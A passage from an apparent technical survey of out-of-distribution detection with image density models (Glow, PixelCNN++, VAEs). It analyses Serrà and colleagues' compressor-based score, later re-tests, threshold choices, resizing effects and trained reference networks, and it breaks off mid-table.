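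The cancellation therefore helps only if the reference codes different kinds of image about equally close to their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state a weaker requirement, that the reference fit the OOD source about as well as the training source, or better. Nobody knows the entropies of photographs and house numbers, but the best code lengths from trained models are upper limits on them. FLIF exceeds PixelCNN++'s 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 by 1.27, and it exceeds the 2.07 of a Glow trained on house numbers by 0.86 on SVHN. PNG exceeds the same limits by 2.95 on CIFAR-10 and 3.61 on SVHN. Judging by these limits, FLIF meets the weaker requirement when CIFAR-10 is the training source and SVHN is the OOD source, and PNG doesn't.

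The split also explains why a detector that flags likelihoods far from the training average in either direction misses some out-of-distribution images. CelebA faces get about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs, but the balance of entropy and divergence may be quite different. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that such a detector accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming images.

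In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon raised the entropy of the OOD images directly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, and ranked images by likelihood alone. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 at a noise standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels out of 256.

Part of this result was inevitable. Noise of that size has an entropy of 3.4 bits per value, and adding it to an independent image gives a source with at least that much entropy. No model can code a source in fewer bits than its entropy, so any model needs at least 3.4 bits per dimension for these noisy house numbers, more than the 3.35 Glow normally needs for CIFAR-10 photographs. The improvement at lower noise levels is more informative, though it also fits the local account, since noise makes neighbouring pixels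 differ.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that entropy can't be the whole explanation. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs gives every house number a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. Real models don't do this, so imperfect fit must also contribute. The paper reports no experiments that separate the two causes, partly because entropy is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions.

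### Densities change with the coordinates

A more basic objection concerns the use of densities at all. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, propose that with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's verdict should not depend on how the input is represented. Someone could store an image as pixel values or in any other format that preserves all its information, and the image would be just as unusual. A density fails this test. If an invertible function f re-expresses x, the new density is

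p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

so the density falls wherever f spreads points apart and rises wherever it pushes them together.

Which of two points has the higher density can depend on how the data are stored. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so the density at 0.9 is nine times the density at 0.1. Storing x² instead gives a uniform density, so the two points become equally dense. Storing x⁴ gives the density 1/(2x²), which is 81 times as high at x = 0.1 as at x = 0.9. A detector that flags the lower-density point would therefore flag 0.1 when x is stored and 0.9 when x⁴ is stored.

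Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem is general. Under weak assumptions, an invertible function can turn any distribution into a uniform one, where all points have the same density. A detector that looks for low or unusual densities then can't tell the points apart. Le Lan and Dinh also show how altering a single dimension of the representation can make the densities follow any ranking an adversary chooses.

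This objection doesn't apply to a ratio of two densities, because both are divided by the same determinant, which cancels. In the example, if the reference is uniform on the original x, the ratio is 2x, which is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. After the change to x⁴, the reference density is 1/(4x³), and the ratio is still 2x.

The cancellation requires that both densities describe the same image. Running FLIF on encrypted images gives code lengths of about 8 bits per value regardless of what the images show, so this uses a different reference density rather than the original one in new coordinates.

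Flagging images with low density is already a ratio test, with a reference that is uniform in whatever coordinates the user picked. Subtracting the compressed size replaces that reference with one chosen deliberately, but the result still depends on the choice. A suitable reference can produce any ranking. For example, multiplying p(x) by a large factor for the images one wants to flag, then rescaling the result so that it sums to 1, gives a reference under which exactly those images score highest. Choosing a reference therefore allows the same freedom that Le Lan and Dinh found in choosing coordinates, so the test's usefulness depends on whether PNG or FLIF is a sensible reference.

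The argument about the choice of coordinates applies to continuous inputs. For exact 8-bit images, a reversible change of format relabels the images without changing their probabilities. PixelCNN++ assigns such probabilities and still ranks house numbers above photographs, so the choice of coordinates can't be the main cause of the reversal.

### Average scores with PNG and FLIF

The table gives the mean of S for a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, calculated from averages that Zhang and colleagues report. The top row is the PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, and the other rows are that value minus each format's average code length.

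| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.12 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| Mean S with FLIF | −1.07 | −0.80 | −1.11 |
| Mean S with WebP | −1.49 | −0.91 | −1.35 |
| Mean S with JPEG2000 | −2.44 | −1.97 | −2.37 |
| Mean S with PNG | −2.75 | −3.55 | −3.29 |

With FLIF, house numbers score 0.27 higher than photographs on average, or about 830 bits per image, so S ranks the two sets correctly. With PNG, they score 0.80 lower, so S still ranks the sets in the wrong order. The results differ because the gap in code length between photographs and house numbers is larger under FLIF than under the PixelCNN, but much smaller under PNG.

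Subtracting FLIF's compressed size does not help detect faces as out-of-distribution. CelebA scores 0.04 lower than CIFAR-10, so a typical face counts as very slightly more familiar than a typical photograph. WebP and JPEG2000 do a little better, although FLIF compresses all three sets into fewer bits than either of them. A compressor's average file size alone doesn't determine how well it works as a reference.

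Every score in the table is negative. The PixelCNN was trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs, yet it encodes images of house numbers and faces in fewer bits than any of the four formats does. This contradicts Serrà and colleagues' expectation that a compressor would predict unfamiliar images better than the trained model.

The AUROC depends on the spread of the scores as well as their averages. Subtraction can reduce the spread considerably, because images with a high negative log-likelihood tend to have a large compressed size too. The stronger this correlation, the better S works. Suppose, for illustration, that within each set both quantities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension. Likelihood alone would then give an AUROC of 0.12 for SVHN. With FLIF's 0.27 advantage, S would reach 0.82 if the correlation were 0.94, but only 0.62 if it were 0.5.

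### Are the published likelihoods in bits?

Serrà and colleagues report average likelihoods that would be the obvious figures to use in this calculation, but their unit is uncertain. The average for CIFAR-10 test images is implausibly low if it is in bits per dimension, but believable if it is in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

That reading fails for house numbers (SVHN). Their value of 1.19 would become 1.72 bits, which is better than the 2.07 of a Glow trained on house numbers. With Zhang and colleagues' FLIF averages, S would be −1.00 for CIFAR-10 and −1.21 for SVHN, so the score would rank house numbers as more familiar than photographs. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of 0.929 for this combination.

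The differences between datasets do look like they are in bits. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.02, compared with 0.99 in Zhang and colleagues' results, and the gap between CelebA and CIFAR-10 is 0.21 in both papers. Most likely, the values are in bits but each is about 0.9 too low, for an unknown reason. A constant error like this doesn't change how S ranks images, but it does affect any rule that compares S with a fixed number.

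### Choosing a threshold

Serrà and colleagues list four ways to use S in practice:

- Rank a batch of new images by S and inspect the highest-scoring ones.
- Flag every image with S above 0, following the Bayesian interpretation.
- Take the scores of the training images and flag new images above a chosen percentile.
- Collect some real OOD images and choose the threshold that gives the desired rate of errors.

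They don't adopt any of these in their experiments, which report only AUROCs.

With a threshold of zero, false alarms are very rare if familiar images resemble draws from the trained model. Suppose the compressor's code for an image is at least k bits shorter than the model's. The model then gives that image at most 2^(−k) times the probability the compressor does. By the Kraft inequality, the compressor's probabilities sum to at most 1, so all such images together have probability at most 2^(−k) under the model. An image drawn from a model such as PixelCNN++ would therefore score above 0.01 less than once in a billion draws.

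The rule misses out-of-distribution images. In the table above, the mean score for house numbers and faces is below zero with all four formats. With FLIF, images of house numbers average about 2,460 bits below the threshold. The rule probably detects little besides extremely simple images, such as single-colour squares, which FLIF can code in almost no bits.

A threshold set at a percentile of the training scores needs no assumption about what OOD images look like, but it can flag too many new images from the same source, because a trained model tends to fit its training images better. Serrà and colleagues found that S with Glow and FLIF separated new CIFAR-10 photographs from the training ones with an AUROC of 0.618. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar images would flag about 11% of the new photographs. Setting the percentile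 on held-out photographs avoids these extra false alarms.

A threshold tuned on known OOD images may not work for other kinds. With the FLIF averages, any threshold between −1.07 and −0.80 classifies the typical house number as OOD and the typical photograph as familiar, but it also classifies the typical face, at −1.11, as familiar.

### The published results

The table gives the AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues report for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. They used the models' own training images as the in-distribution test images, a flaw that later tests avoid.

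| OOD set | Likelihood alone, Glow | Likelihood alone, PixelCNN++ | S, Glow | S, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.589 |

The improvement is largest for simple images. For plain colours, handwritten characters, digits and clothes, likelihood alone gives AUROCs between 0.001 and 0.024, while S gives 1.000 with both models. For pure noise, likelihood alone and S both give 1.000.

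The compressor's code length alone ranks house numbers about as badly as the likelihood does, with an AUROC of 0.077. Subtracting it from the model's code length cancels most of what the two scores share, so the difference ranks house numbers correctly about 95% of the time.

S adds little for photographs that resemble the training data. With PixelCNN++, S barely separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.535. With Glow it reaches 0.736, but it also gives 0.618 for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, so part of its success reflects the difference between new images and training images. For TinyImageNet, S with PixelCNN++ and FLIF does worse than likelihood alone. Serrà and colleagues call this the only such case among the combinations they tried, but their results also show S with PixelCNN++ and JPEG2000 doing worse on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.514 compared with 0.526 for likelihood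 alone.

The CelebA results are higher than expected from Zhang and colleagues' averages, which are almost the same for faces and CIFAR-10 photographs. PixelCNN++ with FLIF reaches 0.776. The two groups used different networks and prepared the faces differently, with Zhang and colleagues cropping them before shrinking them. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of detectors also lists S's CelebA results as 0.736 and 0.535, which are its CIFAR-100 results.

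The choice of compressor can matter as much as the choice of density model.

| Training set and OOD set | Density model | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | Glow | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | PixelCNN++ | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Glow | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
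| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | PixelCNN++ | 0.657 | 0.735 | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |

PNG is weaker than FLIF on SVHN but still useful, although the calculation from average rates predicts a reversed ranking. The OpenCV encoder must therefore have saved many more bits on SVHN, relative to CIFAR-10, than the PNG encoder that produced Zhang and colleagues' figures.

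Serrà and colleagues see a slight tendency for better compressors to give better detectors. The table supports this only in part. JPEG2000 beats FLIF on SVHN, as expected from the averages, but also on TinyImageNet, where its files are larger. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, JPEG2000 is no better than guessing, while FLIF is nearly perfect. This may be because JPEG2000's wavelet transform codes thin, sharp strokes on a black background inefficiently. Subtracting such a long code would lower the digits' scores and make them look familiar.

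Models trained on FashionMNIST give AUROCs of at least 0.997 for all the other OOD sets, whichever compressor is used. Most of these sets are an easy test because they contain colour images, whereas the training images are grey.

Two table captions in the paper's appendix wrongly name PNG as the compressor. One table compares S with likelihood and code length, and the other compares Glow models of different sizes. In both, the scores for the full-size models exactly match the FLIF results elsewhere in the paper. The AUROC of 0.950 for SVHN is therefore a FLIF result, and PNG's is 0.787. The results for code length alone come from the first table, so they may also be for FLIF.

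In the table of model sizes, the smallest Glow, with two scales of 16 steps each, gives an AUROC of 0.765 for SVHN. Three scales of 16 steps give 0.783, and three scales of 32 steps give 0.950. Over the same models, the AUROC rises from 0.741 to 0.863 for CelebA but falls from 0.946 to 0.931 for road signs. Serrà and colleagues suggest that larger models make S more reliable. Larger models can also memorise more of their training images, which would raise the AUROC in a test that uses those images as the familiar ones.

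S compared well with the other detectors of the time. For SVHN, the score from Glow and FLIF beat a likelihood ratio against a separately trained background model (0.912) and a test for unusual likelihoods in either direction (0.420 on pairs of images). An ensemble of generative models did better on colour images, with 1.000 for SVHN and 0.997 for CelebA, but reached 0.766 for MNIST digits, where S reached 0.998. The best detectors that use class labels or extra outlier images scored between 0.966 and 0.991 for SVHN. One of them, trained to recognise a large collection of outlier images, also reached 0.933 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.736 for S with Glow.

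## Independent tests of the compressor score and where it fails

The AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues published for S come from a comparison that favours the score. The in-distribution images were the ones they had trained the density model on, while the OOD images came from the test sets of other datasets. Their paper describes this, and they confirmed it in writing to Schirrmeister and colleagues, who wanted results for test images. Serrà and colleagues could not supply their training code or models at the time, so Schirrmeister and colleagues reimplemented the method.

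### Training images as the familiar images

A density model usually gives its training images shorter codes than new images from the same source, while PNG and FLIF compress both groups equally well. Training images therefore get a lower S, which makes every OOD set look more unusual than it should when compared with them.

The original paper includes a measure of this advantage. Serrà and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 test images against CIFAR-10 training images, where the AUROC should be 0.5 because both sets come from the same source. With PixelCNN++, likelihood alone gave 0.506 and S with FLIF gave 0.514. With Glow, they gave 0.564 and 0.618. Serrà and colleagues describe these values as close to 0.5, which is fair for PixelCNN++ but understates the deviation for Glow.

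Subtracting the compressor's code length makes the advantage larger. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.564 before subtraction means that their averages are 0.23 standard deviations apart, and the 0.618 after it means 0.42. The code length doesn't depend on whether an image was in the training set, so subtracting it should leave the gap between the averages unchanged. But it cancels much of the variation between simple and complex images, which makes the gap larger relative to the spread.

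The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how far the published AUROCs would fall on test images. Raising the average score of familiar images by 0.42 standard deviations lowers the AUROC of Glow with FLIF from 0.950 to about 0.91 for SVHN, and from 0.736 to about 0.63 for CIFAR-100. The flaw therefore has little effect on SVHN, but it could account for almost half of the score's apparent advantage over guessing on CIFAR-100. The size of the flaw also depends on how long a network trains and how closely it fits its training images. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that, under some training settings, the AUROC differed substantially between training and test images.

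### The re-test with PNG on test images

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and scored only test images. To save time, they started from networks they had already trained on web photographs. They also used a smaller PixelCNN++ than the original and trained it for 120 passes through the data instead of 5,000. They then subtracted PNG code lengths and averaged the results over three training runs. They used a fourth image set, LSUN, a large collection of photographs mostly of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, only as an OOD set.

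| Trained on | OOD set | Glow, likelihood alone | Glow, S with PNG | PixelCNN++, likelihood alone | PixelCNN++, S with PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 0.979 | 0.768 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 0.974 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.126 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.571 |
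| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.748 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.137 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.491 | 0.442 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.717 | 0.827 |
| Mean | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.632 | 0.763 |

S still corrects the reversal for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.823 are below the published FLIF results but close to the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues got with PNG, so the re-test roughly confirms their PNG result.

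The original and re-test results agree less closely on CIFAR-100. The original PNG figures were 0.683 with Glow and 0.583 with PixelCNN++, and the re-test gave 0.573 and 0.571. Only the Glow figure fell much, and Glow also has the larger advantage on its own training images. But the two groups trained their networks differently, so the training images may not explain the whole difference.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also ran their version of the method on a Glow model that another developer had trained on CIFAR-10 and published. The results were similar, so their own networks don't seem to be the cause of the lower figures. Zhang and colleagues copied their AUROCs for S with PNG from this re-test, so those aren't further evidence.

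Serrà and colleagues trained models only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, neither of which is as simple as SVHN. When Glow is trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set, likelihood alone separates the two nearly perfectly, at 0.983, and subtracting PNG's code length lowers this to 0.744. CIFAR-10 photographs have longer codes under this model because they are unfamiliar to it and more complex than house numbers. The subtraction removes the part due to complexity, which was helping to separate the two sets.

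S raises Glow's average AUROC over the nine pairs from 0.613 to 0.730. All of that gain comes from the two pairs with SVHN as the OOD set, whose AUROCs rise by 0.67 and 0.58. The other seven pairs lose an average of 0.027 with Glow and 0.020 with PixelCNN++. The score is a good choice when OOD images are expected to be simpler than the in-distribution ones, but the likelihood is probably the better choice when the in-distribution images are simpler.

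### What remains after the subtraction

Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the two codes. Most of a density model's code length encodes local patterns common to all photographs. Subtracting a compressor's code length leaves only the part that depends on the training set if the compressor uses the same number of bits for those patterns. Glow and PNG use different numbers of bits because Glow is a trained convolutional network and PNG combines fixed row filters with DEFLATE.

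Suppose Glow uses 1 bit per value on flat patches and 5 on busy ones, whatever the image shows. The table gives the score S for three made-up compressors.

| Compressor | Bits for flat patches | Bits for busy patches | S for flat patches | S for busy patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches Glow, with a constant overhead | 2 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| varies too little | 3 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| varies too much | 1 | 7 | 0 | −2 |

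With the first compressor, flat and busy patches get the same score, so only the part of the score that depends on the training set can separate images. With the second, busy images still score as slightly more out-of-distribution than flat ones, as they do under likelihood alone. The third overcorrects, so flat images score as more out-of-distribution. This would detect house numbers well with a model trained on photographs, but it would hurt detection with a model trained on house numbers, because there the in-distribution images are flat.

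A better density model isn't necessarily a better reference. Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the code lengths of a PixelCNN++ trained on web photographs from those of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC for detecting SVHN house numbers was only 0.166. The PixelCNN++ needs far fewer bits than Glow for CIFAR images, but the difference is smaller for SVHN, so the subtraction raised the scores of CIFAR images more than those of SVHN images.

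### Tests with variational autoencoders

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, tested S on a third kind of density model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), using PNG and JPEG2000 as compressors. A VAE has an encoder network that summarises an image as a short list of numbers, and a decoder network that turns such a list into a probability for every possible value of each pixel. The probability of an image is an average over all possible lists. They estimated this average from a sample of lists because it can't be computed exactly.

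The table compares their results with the earlier ones, all for models trained on CIFAR-10. The rows from Serrà and colleagues use training images as the familiar images.

| Test by | Density model | Compressor | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | LSUN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | PNG | 0.787 | 0.683 | 0.794 | – | 1.000 |
| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | PNG | 0.787 | 0.583 | 0.756 | – | 1.000 |
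| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | JPEG2000 | 0.974 | 0.757 | 0.701 | – | 1.000 |
| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | JPEG2000 | 0.965 | 0.514 | 0.640 | – | 1.000 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Glow | PNG | 0.754 | 0.573 | – | 0.836 | – |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | PNG | 0.823 | 0.571 | – | 0.876 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | VAE | PNG | 0.912 | – | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.032 |
| Xiao and colleagues | VAE | JPEG2000 | 0.908 | – | 0.564 | 0.315 | 0.054 |

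With the VAE, S does very well on simple images. It raises the AUROC for SVHN from 0.193 to about 0.91, and it reaches at least 0.988 for handwritten digits, clothing and single-colour images with either PNG or JPEG2000. S does much worse on photographs. For LSUN, the AUROC is 0.494 with likelihood alone, 0.624 with S using PNG and 0.315 with S using JPEG2000.

Xiao and colleagues compared S with their own detector, which re-fits the VAE's encoder to each new image and measures how much the estimated log-likelihood improves. The improvement is usually small for familiar images. Their detector reached 0.875 for SVHN, slightly worse than S, but it also reached 0.714 for CelebA and 0.994 for noise. Schirrmeister and colleagues also had a competing method, so neither group had much reason to look for the settings that suit S best. Neither tried FLIF, which gave Serrà and colleagues their best-known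 results.

The failure on noise is the most surprising result, since likelihood alone detects noise perfectly. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of a VAE's likelihoods. Their VAE's average code length per dimension is 4.12 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 5.98 for noise, a gap of 1.86, compared with 5.33 for their Glow and 6.60 for their PixelCNN. Any lossless code needs at least 8 bits per value on average for uniform noise, and PNG needs 5.87 for CIFAR-10 according to Zhang and colleagues, so the compressor's gap is at least 2.1. Because this is larger than the VAE's gap, S ranks the noise as more familiar than the photographs.

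However, 5.98 can't be in bits, because it is below the noise's entropy of 8 bits per value. Xiao and colleagues label the table in bits per dimension but call the same gaps nats in the text. If the VAE's figures are in nats, 5.98 becomes 8.63 bits and the gap becomes 2.7 bits, which may be large enough to remain after PNG's code length is subtracted. The failure could then come partly from subtracting bits from nats. But Xiao and colleagues report that noise sometimes reverses the score with flow models too, although Serrà and colleagues had perfect results for noise with Glow.

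### Choosing a compressor in advance

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, object that no single compressor is best for all kinds of OOD image, and that choosing one builds prior knowledge about the data into the detector. Serrà and colleagues' results support the first claim, since JPEG2000 did better than PNG on house numbers but worse on handwritten digits.

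JPEG2000 was also weak on digits in the independent test. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, Xiao and colleagues measured 0.946 for MNIST with PNG and 0.553 with JPEG2000. JPEG2000 did better on noise, with 1.000 against 0.453 for PNG. On KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, both PNG (0.708) and JPEG2000 (0.599) did worse than likelihood alone (0.731).

A user can still commit to FLIF before seeing any OOD images, so the method doesn't strictly need knowledge of them. But any fixed choice will be poor for some OOD sets, and the same is true of every detector that gives each image one number. Suppose the OOD source produces a single image repeatedly, and that image's score equals the median score of the familiar images. Half of the familiar images then score lower and half score higher, so the AUROC is 0.5, however good the detector is on other OOD sets. L. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath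 proved a general result of this kind in 2021.

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, draw the conclusion that a detector should combine several scores. They left S out of their comparison because, like Havtorn and colleagues, they think that the choice of a compressor requires knowledge of the OOD data. Their own detector uses two measurements from the trained density model:

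- The typicality test measures how far an image's log-likelihood lies from the training average, in either direction.
- The score statistic measures how strongly the image would pull on the network's weights if training continued on it. It adds up the squared gradients of the log-likelihood, each divided by its usual size on training images.

Each measurement becomes a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images that are at least as unusual by that measurement. Fisher's method combines the two p-values as −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂). For example, p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 give 11.0. If the measurements are independent, a familiar image scores at least that high about 2.6% of the time, so here the two together are stronger evidence than either alone.

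For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the combined test reached 0.861 and 0.868 with two Glows, compared with 0.754 for S with PNG in the re-test. With PixelCNN++ it reached only 0.683 and 0.730, compared with 0.823 for S. The two papers used different networks, so small gaps mean little. But with SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the combined test reached at least 0.988 with both kinds of model, while S with PNG reached 0.744 and 0.768.

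Bergamin and colleagues also show why a detector needs testing in both directions. The size of the gradient, without dividing it by its usual size, detected SVHN fairly well with models trained on CIFAR-10 (0.78 to 0.86), but scored 0.267 when they trained PixelCNN++ on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10.

They also set a threshold for the combined test, using a standard statistical procedure that limits the share of flagged images that are really familiar. With a model trained on CIFAR-10 and any limit below 20%, the procedure flagged only five images, and all five were familiar. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore be useless to someone who needs few false alarms. Serrà and colleagues, Schirrmeister and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues all judge S mainly by its AUROC.

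Reporting a single AUROC to three decimals also overstates its certainty. Bergamin and colleagues saved one CIFAR-10 Glow model at two points in training, both with an average code length of 3.62 bits per dimension. The score statistic's AUROC for SVHN was 0.794 at one point and 0.689 at the other.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

S fails almost completely when the two image sets have the same local patterns. In the re-test, models trained on CIFAR-10 barely detected CIFAR-100 images, and models trained on CIFAR-100 did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. Other likelihood-based scores have the same problem. Bergamin and colleagues found no score above about 0.6 for CIFAR-100 across five density models trained on CIFAR-10.

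Adding the AUROCs from the two directions is a way to check whether a score depends on the training set. If a score put images in the same order whichever set the model was trained on, the two AUROCs would add up to 1. For example, if a random CIFAR-100 image outranked a random CIFAR-10 image 57% of the time, the reverse would happen 43% of the time. A perfect detector would reach 1 in both directions, for a total of 2.

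| Pair, with Glow | Likelihood alone, sum of both directions | S with PNG, sum of both directions |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-100 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

For the pairs with SVHN, the subtraction reveals information about the training set that is hard to see in the likelihood alone. For the two CIFAR sets, there is almost no such information to reveal. The AUROC of 0.573 mostly reflects a fixed difference between the images themselves, so the AUROC in the other direction falls below 0.5.

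A better compressor can't solve this, because S gets all its information about the training set from the density model, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-100 contains very little. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that this Glow needs 3.43 bits per dimension for CIFAR-100 test images, the same as a Glow trained on web photographs of all kinds.

The overlap in content between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 is a smaller part of the problem. If a share f of the OOD images looks exactly like the familiar ones, even a perfect detector can only guess on those, and its AUROC is 1 − f/2. An overlap of 10% would limit the AUROC to 0.95. About 85% of CIFAR-100 would have to look like CIFAR-10 to limit it to 0.573.

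### Resizing

Most of the public image sets need resizing before a 32 × 32 model can score them, and the resizing method can decide the result. Bergamin and colleagues shrank the same CelebA faces in three ways and scored them by likelihood alone with models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Hierarchical VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.564 |
| Lanczos | 0.828 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
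| Nearest neighbour | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.896 |

Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which gives soft images. Lanczos resizing uses a wider weighted average that keeps edges sharper. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and discards the rest, so shrinking a face from 178 pixels across to 32 keeps roughly one pixel in every five or six in each row. Neighbouring pixels in the result were originally some distance apart and often differ a lot. The density models assign such rough images a low likelihood and flag them. Changing only the resizing method, on the same faces, raises Glow's AUROC from near guessing to 0.932.

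Bergamin and colleagues made this comparison because published AUROCs for Glow on this pair disagreed widely. Their bilinear results were close to those in the papers that reported poor detection, while their nearest-neighbour results were closer to those in a paper that reported good detection.

They did not test S, but resizing should affect it too, because PNG and FLIF also need more bits for the rougher images. S stays the same only if the compressor's code length grows by exactly as much as the density model's, and the losses with PNG suggest that the two often change by different amounts. Differences in image preparation may therefore explain some of the disagreement about S on photographs, where AUROCs range from 0.315 to 0.876 for LSUN and from 0.564 to 0.863 for CelebA. Serrà and colleagues used bilinear resizing.

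### Noise, greyscale and JPEG

Noise can greatly lengthen an image's code even when it is too weak to hide what the image shows. The eight-pixel coder from the explanation of code lengths uses 21 bits for the row 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 102, 103, 103. Changing seven of the values by one brightness level each can turn this row into 101, 100, 102, 102, 101, 103, 102, 104. The residuals become −1, +2, 0, −1, +2, −1 and +2, and the code grows to 48 bits.

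The effect on S depends on the density model. For pure noise, Xiao and colleagues report code lengths of 9.38 bits per dimension for their Glow and 10.17 for their PixelCNN, while storing the raw values takes 8 bits. A compressor that stays close to 8 bits therefore gives noise a high S with these models, and heavy grain should raise a photograph's S too. With their VAE, the score moved the other way, so the same grain might make a photograph look more in-distribution.

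Converting a photograph to greyscale replaces red, green and blue with one weighted average. Schirrmeister and colleagues used weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. If the result is stored as three identical channels, FLIF codes the two colour channels in almost no bits. PixelCNN++ may need more. If it predicts green from red with a bell curve whose standard deviation is four brightness levels, the correct value has a probability of only about 0.1 and takes 3.3 bits to code, even when the prediction is exactly right. A network trained on colour photographs can partly adapt when all the earlier pixels are grey, but it has seen few such images in training. Converting a familiar photograph to greyscale should therefore raise S.

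An AUROC of 1.000 on greyscale sets such as Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST may reflect the missing colour and black backgrounds as much as the unfamiliar content, which makes these perfect results less impressive.

Unlike noise, JPEG compression can shorten an image's lossless code. A JPEG encoder divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds off the weaker ones. This can remove faint grain on a wall, leaving blocks of a single brightness that take very few bits to code. Saving the decoded image as a PNG doesn't bring the grain back, so a photograph that was once a JPEG can have a much shorter code than the camera's original.

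Shrinking an image hides most of these traces of earlier compression. When a face image is shrunk from 178 pixels across to 32, an 8-pixel block becomes less than 1.5 pixels wide. The traces matter more at full size, where a detector could separate image sets by how strongly they were compressed before.

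## Trained models in place of PNG and FLIF

PNG makes a poor reference model mainly because it codes the local patterns in photographs differently from Glow or PixelCNN++. A second neural network can match those models more closely. Researchers have tried networks trained on broad collections of photographs and networks restricted to neighbouring pixels. A later detector of AI-generated images uses a learned lossless coder without a second model.

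### A reference network trained on web photographs

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow model, Tiny-Glow, on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, then fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The OOD score is the code length under the fine-tuned copy minus the code length under Tiny-Glow. It has the same form as S, with Tiny-Glow in place of the compressor, and one Tiny-Glow can be used with many fine-tuned copies. They built a Tiny-PixelCNN in the same way.

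The table gives the AUROCs for all four combinations. Each column heading names the specialised network, then the reference it subtracts.

| Trained on | OOD set | Glow, Tiny-Glow | Glow, Tiny-PixelCNN | PixelCNN++, Tiny-PixelCNN | PixelCNN++, Tiny-Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or LSUN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
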